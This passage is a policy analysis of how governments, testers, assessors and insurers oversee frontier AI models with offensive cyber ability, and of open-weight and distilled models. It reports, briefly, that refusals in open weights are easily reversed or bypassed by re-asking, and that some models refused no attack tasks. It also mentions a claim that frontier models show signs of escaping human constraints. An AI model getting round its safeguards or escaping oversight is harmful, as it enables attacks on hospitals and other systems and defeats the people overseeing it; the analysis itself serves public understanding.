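A licensing system needs an authority that can refuse a release and a penalty for developers who release without permission. Critics argue that the United States now has both. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created such a system, but argues that together the steps amount to one. It treats the directive against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer.

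The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation both make this complaint. The foundation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the executive order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". The paper's author had predicted this when Trump signed the order.

OpenAI's behaviour is weaker evidence than it first appears. Axios reports that the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so it was not simply reacting to the threat. It may also have wanted a good relationship with a government that buys its products. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, which is how officials talk about a licence.

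In one respect, developers are worse off than they would be under a formal licensing system. A company applying for an ordinary licence usually has written criteria to meet and can challenge a refusal. If officials discourage an AI developer from releasing a model, the developer has no refusal to challenge, because officially it never needed permission.

### The secret framework

The agencies finished the review procedure by their August deadline, and the White House showed it to selected companies on August 4. Fortune (2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to it. They had seen a draft earlier and suggested changes, but they could not scan or photograph the final version. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) describes them as "essentially relying on memory".

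Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) pieced together the main terms from people who had been briefed:

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either.
- It excludes open models, and explicitly does not restrict them after release.
- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment, fewer employees can use it, and detailed logs record who does.
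- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, and no single agency is in charge.

The security measures are sensible because they protect a dangerous model more strictly than an ordinary confidential file, which general security standards do not. But they apply only during the review, and stolen weights would be just as dangerous a month later.

The definition is much less satisfactory. One of Axios' sources summarised it as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". Large developers can call an official and ask, but a smaller company that was not at the meeting may not know whether the framework applies to it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and the right wants the text published.

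The framework also has no process for companies to report publicly when an unreleased model causes harm. This omission is surprising because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face only weeks before.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. The group also wants to know which companies take part and what legal authority the government relies on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

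In a letter of October 30, the government withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total, but it had to list them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated July 31. In another 28 records, mostly emails, officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. The earliest is from June 25, so officials were approving partners about five weeks before the framework was ready.

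The only record listed on legal authority is a draft executive order from May, which the government withheld as privileged. The public has not seen any fuller legal justification.

The government withheld the framework partly on national security grounds, under an exemption meant for classified information. When Axios asked in August why the framework was not public, a White House official replied, "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them". That reply suggests the framework is unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the exemption. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it reviewed in early November.

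Some secrecy is reasonable. A list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking model would interest anyone who wanted to steal that access, as the private forum group did in April. But the government could publish the definition of a covered model, the time limits and the way to contest a decision, since these would be of little use to a thief.

### Who does the testing?

CAISI has no power to approve or block a model. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page that uses the centre's new name, describes it as the AI industry's main government contact for testing and joint research.

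The centre's independence is now in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

A government tester that publishes nothing cannot help the public judge whether a company's warning is genuine or just marketing. In June, the public learned CAISI's opinion of Fable 5's safeguards from Anthropic.

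In October the White House launched a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the task force and may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

### Make it binding, limit it or drop it?

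Some critics accept government review but object to how the administration runs it. Transformer argues that licensing might be necessary because private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. But it objects that the June decision came without formal testing or an agreed threshold, and after customers had started using the model. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

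Others worry more about who holds the power. The Center for American Progress imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a model before an election, or holding back a model to help a competitor the president's family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. But when the administration issued the June directive, it was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military use of the company's models. Transformer could not tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. In a separate case in August, a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted unlawfully when it labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

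That ruling shows that a company can win against the government, but that the courts can be slow. The Pentagon dispute had been going on since February. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days and GPT-5.6 was in preview for 13, so an ordinary lawsuit would probably have finished far too late to help either company.

A third group thinks that the controls mainly help China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), written during the restrictions, warned that they could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Delays of two or three weeks are unlikely to slow research much, but losing foreign customers is a more serious worry. Foreign businesses that relied on Fable 5 lost access on a Friday evening without warning, and Washington cannot switch off a Chinese model that a business runs on its own computers. A formal process with notice periods would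 reduce this problem but not remove it.

The simplest alternative is to keep the system voluntary. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, supports a proposal in which companies give CAISI access to models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. The proposal would need no new law and would give officials time to prepare. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for such testing since 2024. However, the proposal would not help if a company ignored a bad result, and Anthropic refused to pause in June.

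### What a law would have to settle

A president alone probably cannot make approval compulsory. Just Security argues that the courts would quickly block a permit system unless an existing law allowed it or Congress passed a new one. Under the major questions doctrine, judges also expect Congress to clearly authorise any agency decision of great economic or political importance, which would very likely include stopping the release of the most advanced AI models. A new statute would solve this problem, though it could still face free-speech challenges, particularly over published weights.

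Congress has several proposals to start from. The Congressional Research Service mentions the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, a 2025 bill that would require evaluations of certain models before release, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that includes security testing for frontier models. The Center for American Progress describes two newer bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the problems it raises. It wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with safeguards against abuse.

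The main positions differ most on who makes the final decision and how a company could contest it.

| | Who decides on release | On what basis | How a company could contest it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | Officially the company, in practice also several federal offices | A classified cyber test and undefined terms | No published procedure |
| James Madison Institute | The company, after voluntary testing | CAISI's findings, which are not binding | Not needed, because nobody can block a release |
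| Anthropic's position in June | The company, unless the government blocks the release | Technical facts, under rules set by law | A fair and transparent process, details left open |
| Center for American Progress | The company, unless the president temporarily restricts the model | Requirements for Congress to write | Courts, with a possible override by Congress |

The last two positions are compatible. Anthropic describes how the government should make a decision, and the Center for American Progress adds what should happen if the government decides badly. Neither settles how dangerous a model or a jailbreak must be before the government can act, which is the hardest technical question. Without that threshold, a law could give officials much the same discretion they have now.

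In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more demanding law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Frontier developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could block risky training as well as releases, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Unlike release rules, powers over training would also cover unreleased models.

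David Sacks called this plan "regulatory capture" too. Embedded evaluators would burden small developers more than large ones, but the current system is open to the same charge. The companies that saw the framework in August had also suggested changes to it, while smaller competitors could not read it. If those companies set up a self-regulatory organisation, they would have even more influence over the rules. A published bill would at least let competitors see what Anthropic had asked for and argue against it before Congress voted.

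## Which other institutions could oversee these models?

No existing institution can both test the strongest AI models well and stop their release. The EU AI Office has the legal power to stop a release, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has the best public record of testing, and a few private assessors now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI on terms the companies agreed to.

### Five tests for an overseer

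An institution that oversees models able to attack computers needs:

- legal power to stop a release or attach conditions to it
- access to the model, preferably before release and with the safeguards switched off
- staff with the skill to test it
- independence from developers and from politicians
- enough speed to decide before a newer model makes the decision irrelevant.

Speed matters more here than in most regulation. If models keep improving at the pace AISI measured in February, the newest models at the end of a year-long investigation will complete cyber tasks almost six times as long as the newest models could at the start.

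| Institution | Power over a release | Access to models | Technical skill | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | None of its own | Voluntary | High | Weak from politics | Weeks |
| AISI (Britain) | None | Voluntary | Very high | Government body that relies on developers' goodwill | Days to weeks |
| NCSC (Britain) | None | No right to it | High, mainly in defence | Part of an intelligence agency | Days, for warnings |
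| EU AI Office | Can restrict or withdraw a model | Can demand it | Less proven | Part of the European Commission | Probably months |
| Germany's planned institute | Unlikely under EU law | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge | Too early to judge |
| Financial supervisors | Over banks only | Mostly through banks | High on banks, lower on models | Good from AI developers | Fast for warnings, slow for rules |
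| Frontier Model Forum | None | What members choose to share | High | Funded by developers | Fast |
| Embedded assessors | None | Inside the company | High | Work on terms agreed with the company | Fast, unless publication is delayed |
| Insurers and auditors | Indirect, through contracts | By contract | Varies | Usually paid by the client | Often yearly |

CAISI, which tests AI models for the US government, has good access and skill. In June it tested Fable 5's safeguards within the 18 days that the export controls lasted. But the White House makes the decisions under a framework it has not published, so outsiders can't tell how much CAISI's findings affect those decisions.

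### Britain's testers can be shut out

AISI has existed since November 2023. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing frontier models before release, and with recruiting excellent engineers for less than private companies pay. Several other national institutes, and independent testers in the US and elsewhere, use its free testing software, Inspect.

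AISI has no legal right to see any model. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The administration wanted to secure American systems before partners got the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month, so AISI's problems may have started before the request became public. The administration then reversed its decision, as The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) reported on October 12.

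AISI had lost its early access for 17 days, longer than the 13 days GPT-5.6 took to go from a limited preview to general sale. The American reason had some merit, since every additional tester is another place from which access could leak. But the request came from a government that works closely with AISI, and a less friendly one could keep the restriction in place for longer.

Relying on goodwill could also affect what AISI publishes, because an institute that needs a developer's permission for its next test has a reason to soften its current report on that developer. There is no public evidence that AISI has done this. A right of access would remove the suspicion. It would also help in the most important case, when a developer expects its model to do badly.

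In November a committee of MPs asked for such a right. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee "action when public and company safety assessments differ." The MPs list ten gaps in British law, including the lack of powers to obtain a model, to make companies report incidents and to halt deployment. They also want controls on how developers use models internally.

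*Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that another parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, had already asked for a new oversight body with authority over the whole AI supply chain. Creating a separate regulator, rather than giving AISI the power to block models, would keep AISI out of enforcement. Companies show AISI their unfinished work partly because it cannot punish them, and engineers may prefer research to enforcement. AISI could keep testing models while the regulator decided whether to block them, as long as the law required developers to cooperate with both.

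Britain's other candidate, the NCSC, is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. It advises organisations and helps them deal with attacks, but it can't block a model. Its warnings can also go out of date quickly if they are based only on public models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites the NCSC's finding of March 2026 that, in 18 months, the best public models had gone from making almost no progress in an attack on a realistic simulated company network to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65, and no public model had finished the attack. Within weeks, AISI reported that Mythos Preview, which was not public, had completed an attack of this kind.

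The NCSC could do more without new powers. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that organisations using commercial AI tools should, where possible, run British-controlled tools on the same work and send the NCSC and AISI cleaned-up data on how they compare. The agencies would learn which kinds of flaw the British tools miss. They would have to guard the results carefully, because the same data could show Britain's enemies which flaws its defenders overlook.

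### The EU AI Office can restrict a model

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to use it to enforce the AI Act's duties on the most powerful general-purpose models. Riegler and colleagues summarise its powers, which the Act sets out in stages:

1. Under Article 91 it can request documents and other information from the developer.
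2. Under Article 92 it can evaluate the model if that information is not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access through the developer's usual interface or by other means, including source code.
3. Under Article 93 it can ask the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. Under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer that refuses, by up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

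For a developer with a turnover of $40 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.2 billion. That is enough to make most companies respond to the Commission, and AISI has no equivalent power. The Act also gives developers protections that American companies lacked in June. The Commission must share its preliminary findings with the developer and let it respond before imposing a fine. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel or reduce the fine.

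These protections take time. Requesting information, evaluating a model and discussing remedies could easily take several months, whereas the US government got Fable 5 taken offline in a day. The Act also doesn't require developers to get approval before a release, so the AI Office may start investigating after customers have begun using the model. The office has had these powers for only four months, which is too short to know how willing the Commission is to use them against an American company while negotiating with Washington about other things.

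The power to restrict a model is also less useful against hacking than against most other harms. If the Commission removed a model from the European market, a criminal elsewhere could still use it against a hospital in Lyon, but the hospital's security team would lose access to it. It would usually make more sense for the Commission to require better safeguards everywhere, backed by the threat of a fine.

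The AI Office also has no settled way to measure the danger, so a developer could have good grounds to contest an unfavorable evaluation.

Germany is planning its own institute. It probably could not block a frontier model, because the Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. But the Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and a German institute could supply them. Recruiting may be the hard part, because ten countries besides Britain already have a body like AISI, including France and Japan, and all of them need people who could earn more at an AI company.

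### Financial supervisors can compel banks

Banks are an obvious target for a model that finds flaws in old software. The announcement of Mythos Preview worried finance ministries as well as security agencies. RUSI mentions press reports of concern about banks and their regulators, and quotes Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, calling the danger an "unknown-unknown".

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England can inspect the banks they supervise and order them to fix weaknesses. The US Treasury coordinates the financial industry's defence against cyberattacks. None of them can order Anthropic or OpenAI to hold back a model, so their powers are most useful for getting financial firms to install security patches.

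Bank supervisors have some influence over suppliers. Under Britain's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, the Treasury can designate a company as critical to the financial system. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority can then set rules for the services that company sells to banks. If enough banks came to depend on one AI developer, the Treasury could designate it. The American equivalent, the Bank Service Company Act, lets federal supervisors examine companies that do certain work for banks. Both laws protect banks from the failure of a supplier, but neither covers a model used by a criminal who has no connection to a bank.

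Banks are also large customers of AI developers. If supervisors told banks to buy AI services only from developers that accept independent testing, developers would have a commercial reason to accept it. This would be quicker than passing a new law on AI, but it wouldn't affect developers that don't need banks as customers.

### Assessors inside the companies

Private bodies have the opposite problem from financial supervisors, since they are close to the models but can't compel anyone.

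The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a confidential channel through which its six member companies share vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The Forum's director, Meserole, argues that governments should strengthen such channels because building on "trusted relationships" is quicker than creating new institutions. That is plausible for warnings, which are most useful in the first few hours, but it is a poor argument for leaving oversight to the Forum, because its members decide what to share. Meserole also asks governments to clarify what companies may share under competition and export law, and when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. Both requests are reasonable, although the second could lead to more secrecy.

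Embedded assessors see much more. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

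As OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the research nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom bank supervisors station inside large banks. Like those examiners, they see the company's daily work, including work on models that nobody outside the company has used. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it, while bank examiners work for the state and the bank can't remove them. A developer that ignores METR also mainly risks embarrassment, whereas a bank that ignores its examiner risks a penalty.

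Some redaction is necessary, but readers can't tell whether each redaction protects the public or the company. A government body could read the full text and check that each deletion was justified. Failing that, the assessor could state how many passages the company removed and whether any affected the conclusions.

Delays may matter more than redactions. OpenAI released GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra within about five months, so a report held back for three months could easily describe a model most customers no longer use. A fixed limit on delays, shorter than the 90 days usually allowed for software flaws, would help.

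### Auditors and insurers

An audit is worth little if the company can choose a lenient standard. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help write the requirements for testing firms, particularly those that test AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that assesses such firms, could then certify those that meet the requirements. Buyers would get a list of competent testers, and AISI would not have to examine every model itself.

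Accreditation deals with incompetence better than with conflicts of interest, because a certified firm still wants its client to hire it again. A regulator could reduce this conflict by choosing the auditor and billing the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to support the growth of the British testing industry, which the government thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. This would give AISI conflicting roles, because a body that promotes testing firms may hesitate to criticize one for bad work.

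Insurers have a stronger motive to be strict, because they lose money when an attack succeeds. They can refuse to cover a hospital that lacks multi-factor login, or charge it more. Their influence over a developer depends on liability law. An insurer pays only for losses that its customer would otherwise bear, so if the developer isn't liable for the hospital's losses, its insurer has no financial reason to ask how well it contains its models. The strict liability that the Future of Life Institute wants would give the insurer a reason to ask.

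Insurers also struggle with losses that happen all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 hospitals, and each has a 1% chance a year of a break-in that costs $10 million.

Expected payout: 1,000 × 1% × $10 million = $100 million a year

If the break-ins are unrelated, the insurer will pay between about $40 million and $160 million in most years, and can set its prices accordingly. If instead all the hospitals run the same software and one exploit works on all of them, the expected payout is still $100 million, but it comes from a 1% chance of paying $10 billion. Few insurers could survive that loss, so they would cap their cover or exclude such attacks. A model that can write exploits for widely used software makes these large losses more likely, so insurers would probably withdraw from the cases where the discipline they impose would be most useful.

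### The Manchester Compact

National bodies can't oversee every developer, and Britain hopes to fill part of the gap by agreement. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

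- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third guardrails would help most with the models discussed here. Independent checks that all G20 members accepted would make it harder for a government to shut out an ally's testers, as happened in September. But the announcement doesn't specify who would choose the experts, what they could demand or what would happen if a model failed. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and they may answer some of these questions.

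Countries will agree more easily on weak terms than on strong ones. In September the whole G20, including China and Russia, backed an American accord that The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) describes as light-touch. That same week, a social media account affiliated with the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV accused the United States of using safety boundaries to control AI, and singled out Anthropic.

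China has not rejected the idea of safety standards. On November 3 its economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. That month, an essay in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints. China seems to object mostly to Americans drawing the boundaries, so it might accept a text that neither country wrote.

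Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI could be an "honest broker" because it belongs to neither AI superpower, but China may disagree. In July AISI and CAISI jointly published an assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, one week after its developer announced it and before the planned release of its weights. The assessment was impressively fast and showed that testers from two countries can work together, but it also put Britain's institute on the American side of a test of a Chinese product. AISI would be more credible as a broker if Chinese testers were invited to examine American models on similar terms, though the American government would probably not allow it.

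Woodward and Rogoyski more narrowly propose that countries without frontier developers negotiate guarantees of access with the countries that have them. For Britain, a promise that AISI would get each model at the same time as CAISI might be worth more than a general statement by twenty governments, and it would need the agreement of only one other government.

The government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a law dedicated to AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A G20 text usually binds nobody until national parliaments act on it, so AISI could spend all of 2027 without a right of access even if the negotiations succeed. Meanwhile, the government is passing a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires essential services such as hospitals and power companies to report serious attacks within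 24 hours. The bill, as the Prime Minister's Office describes it, tightens the rules for organisations that could be attacked and does not regulate the developers of AI models.

### One lead body or several?

A single lead body would make it clear who is responsible, and a victim of an attack would know whom to call. Under the American framework, several offices review a model and none is in charge, so a developer can't be sure whose approval it needs, and the public doesn't know whom to blame if a bad model gets through. Each institution that can use an unreleased model is also another target for thieves, so having fewer of them reduces the risk of a leak like the one in April, when strangers used a contractor's login.

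The main argument for having several oversight bodies is that a single one can fail completely. It might lose its staff to the companies it oversees, or a government might tell it what to conclude. CAISI, for example, has had recent troubles and has stopped publishing research. If it were the world's only tester, the public would have seen very little about the strongest models since then. Several testers also bring different knowledge, since a bank supervisor understands payment systems and a laboratory like METR understands how agents behave.

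Testing and deciding are separate jobs, however, and numbers help with only one of them. Suppose three testers examine a model, and each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

In practice, the chance would be higher, because testers who share the same software and methods tend to make the same mistakes. The widespread use of AISI's Inspect software makes results easier to compare but also makes shared mistakes more likely, so at least one tester should use different tools.

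Now suppose that each of the three could block a release on its own, and that each has a 10% chance of wrongly condemning a safe model. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 27.1%

Developers would lose more than a quarter of their safe releases, and defenders would have to wait for tools they need. It therefore makes sense for several bodies to test a model and for one to read all their reports, decide whether to allow its release, and publish its reasons. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly wants the government to decide what risk is acceptable, informed by research institutions and answerable to Parliament.

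The EU is closest to this arrangement, since the Commission can already decide and can appoint outside experts to test. Britain has testers, but Parliament would have to create the power to decide. The United States has testers, and its officials are willing to stop a release, but it has no published rules for how test results should affect that decision.

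## Can rules reach open-weight models and foreign developers?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can control who uses the model. A government can set conditions before publication and afterwards regulate the companies that rent out the computers large models need. It has almost no way to reach someone who runs a copy on their own machines. This problem became more urgent in December 2026, when AISI reported that a Chinese open-weight model had attacked simulated networks about as well as Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5.

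### What a developer gives up

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, can't monitor people who have downloaded its weights or cut off their access, whereas Anthropic can do both with customers of Mythos 5. Moonshot also can't recall the weights, and better safeguards in a newer version reach only the users who choose to install it.

Refusal training stays in the published weights, but AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people who have the weights can often reverse it easily. They may not need to, since AISI's testers simply asked again a few times when DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task. GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

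An attacker with a private copy can also afford to fail. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of network once in ten attempts. The chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is:

1 − 0.9^20 = 88%

If the model ran on Anthropic's servers, the company would have 20 chances to notice the attacks, whereas only the victim can notice attacks made with a private copy.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

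AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well, then counting the months between their releases. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's own index of cyber benchmarks and reports a similar gap for GLM-5.3. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is the newest comparison.

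| Test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, single skills | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, single skills | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, cyber ranges | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's cyber index | GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |
| AISI, new cyber ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | about 5 months, counted to the release of the weights |

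AISI considers its range results weaker evidence than its single-skill results because it has fewer ranges. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it did not tune its setup to maximize their performance. Epoch AI has measured an average gap of four months in general ability since January 2026, so open-weight models may be a little further behind in hacking than in other work.

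Defenders need this time to repair their systems. The usual 90-day disclosure window plus the 43 days organisations take on average to resolve a critical flaw comes to 133 days, or about 4.4 months. That is longer than the four months at the low end of AISI's range, and a flaw that first waits months for a human reviewer could take longer than even the seven months at the high end.

### Kimi K3 and its successor

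Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. On July 23, British and American government testers published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

The first test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a complete exploit. K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2 at 24%. But K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities.

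The second test was The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a small company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying either kind of attack.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This makes the comparison a fair measure of skill, but it understates how useful K3 is to a criminal, who can use all of K3's ability but usually only part of a closed model's.

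Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A licence can give the developer grounds to sue a business that breaks its terms, but it is little use against an anonymous criminal.

Moonshot released its next model, K3.1 Pro, in October and the model's weights in November. On a small simulated network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. K3.1 Pro also succeeded once on a harder version, which Mythos 5 nearly completed (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*). There were too few attempts to tell which model is better. The true success rate on the first network could be anywhere from about 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and from 3% to 56% for Mythos 5.

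K3.1 Pro refused nothing, and each successful attack cost about $42. As in AISI's earlier tests, the ranges had no active defenders. Neither model completed Zero Energy, the hardest range, which two OpenAI models had solved. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same while open-weight models have become more capable.

The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach today's closed frontier in 2027. AISI estimates that they trail closed models by four to seven months, so they would match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and June 2027.

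### Distillation

A developer that is behind can catch up faster through distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. If those answers include the commands an agent used to complete a task, the developer's model can also learn how to work through such tasks. The developer can collect the answers through an ordinary account, or thousands of them, without access to the stronger model's weights.

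There is good evidence that Chinese companies have tried this on a large scale. In February, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* described over 13 million exchanges that Anthropic traced to the Chinese company MiniMax, aimed at agentic coding and tool use. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax changed its approach within 24 hours. Anthropic also accused Moonshot of trying to reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and said technical details of the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

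The US government has made similar accusations. In April, a White House memo described proxy accounts that helped mostly China-based actors avoid detection, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The joint September advisory named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accused them of extracting billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

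It is much harder to tell how many months distillation saves, because these companies also do their own research and outsiders can't compare K3 with a version trained without Claude's answers. In July, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of stealing American technology, and US officials said it had distilled models including Fable 5. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Moonshot employee Randy Xian joking that the company must have trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had gone public on July 1.

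Xian's reply does not settle the matter, because Fable 5 had also been on sale for three days in June, and a company can distil from a new teacher model in the last stage of training, after building most of its own model. But AI researchers were right to complain that the officials had offered little evidence. Some also argued that a model's output has no copyright, so copying it is not theft of intellectual property. That matters in a lawsuit, but it doesn't affect how dangerous the student model is.

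The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor exploit scores. This is plausible because a model trained on the outputs of one that refuses to write exploits has few examples to learn from. In that case, Anthropic's safeguards would also slow down models that Anthropic doesn't control. Any delay was short, though, because K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new ranges within months.

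American rules can reach foreign developers who train their models on the outputs of an American company's model, because those outputs come from the company's servers. The government could require AI companies to verify large customers, look for coordinated accounts and share what they find. More identity checks would also burden honest foreign users, and a determined company could still buy access through intermediaries.

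### Computers, hosts and harnesses

Large models need a lot of hardware even when the weights are free. Woodward and Rogoyski give K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights. If each one took half a byte, a common level of compression, the model would need:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

That would fill the memory of about ten AI chips with 141 gigabytes each. Most criminals don't own that much hardware, but they can rent it, and a government or a large criminal group could buy it.

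Export controls on chips therefore do more to slow the training of new models than to stop people from using published ones. Even their effect on training is limited. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) finds evidence that controls restrict Chinese companies' computing power, but notes that developers can compensate with more efficient algorithms and designs. DeepSeek released highly competitive models despite the controls. Chip rules can't control small models, and Riegler and colleagues' laptop experiment showed that even a very small one can help find flaws if it has a good harness.

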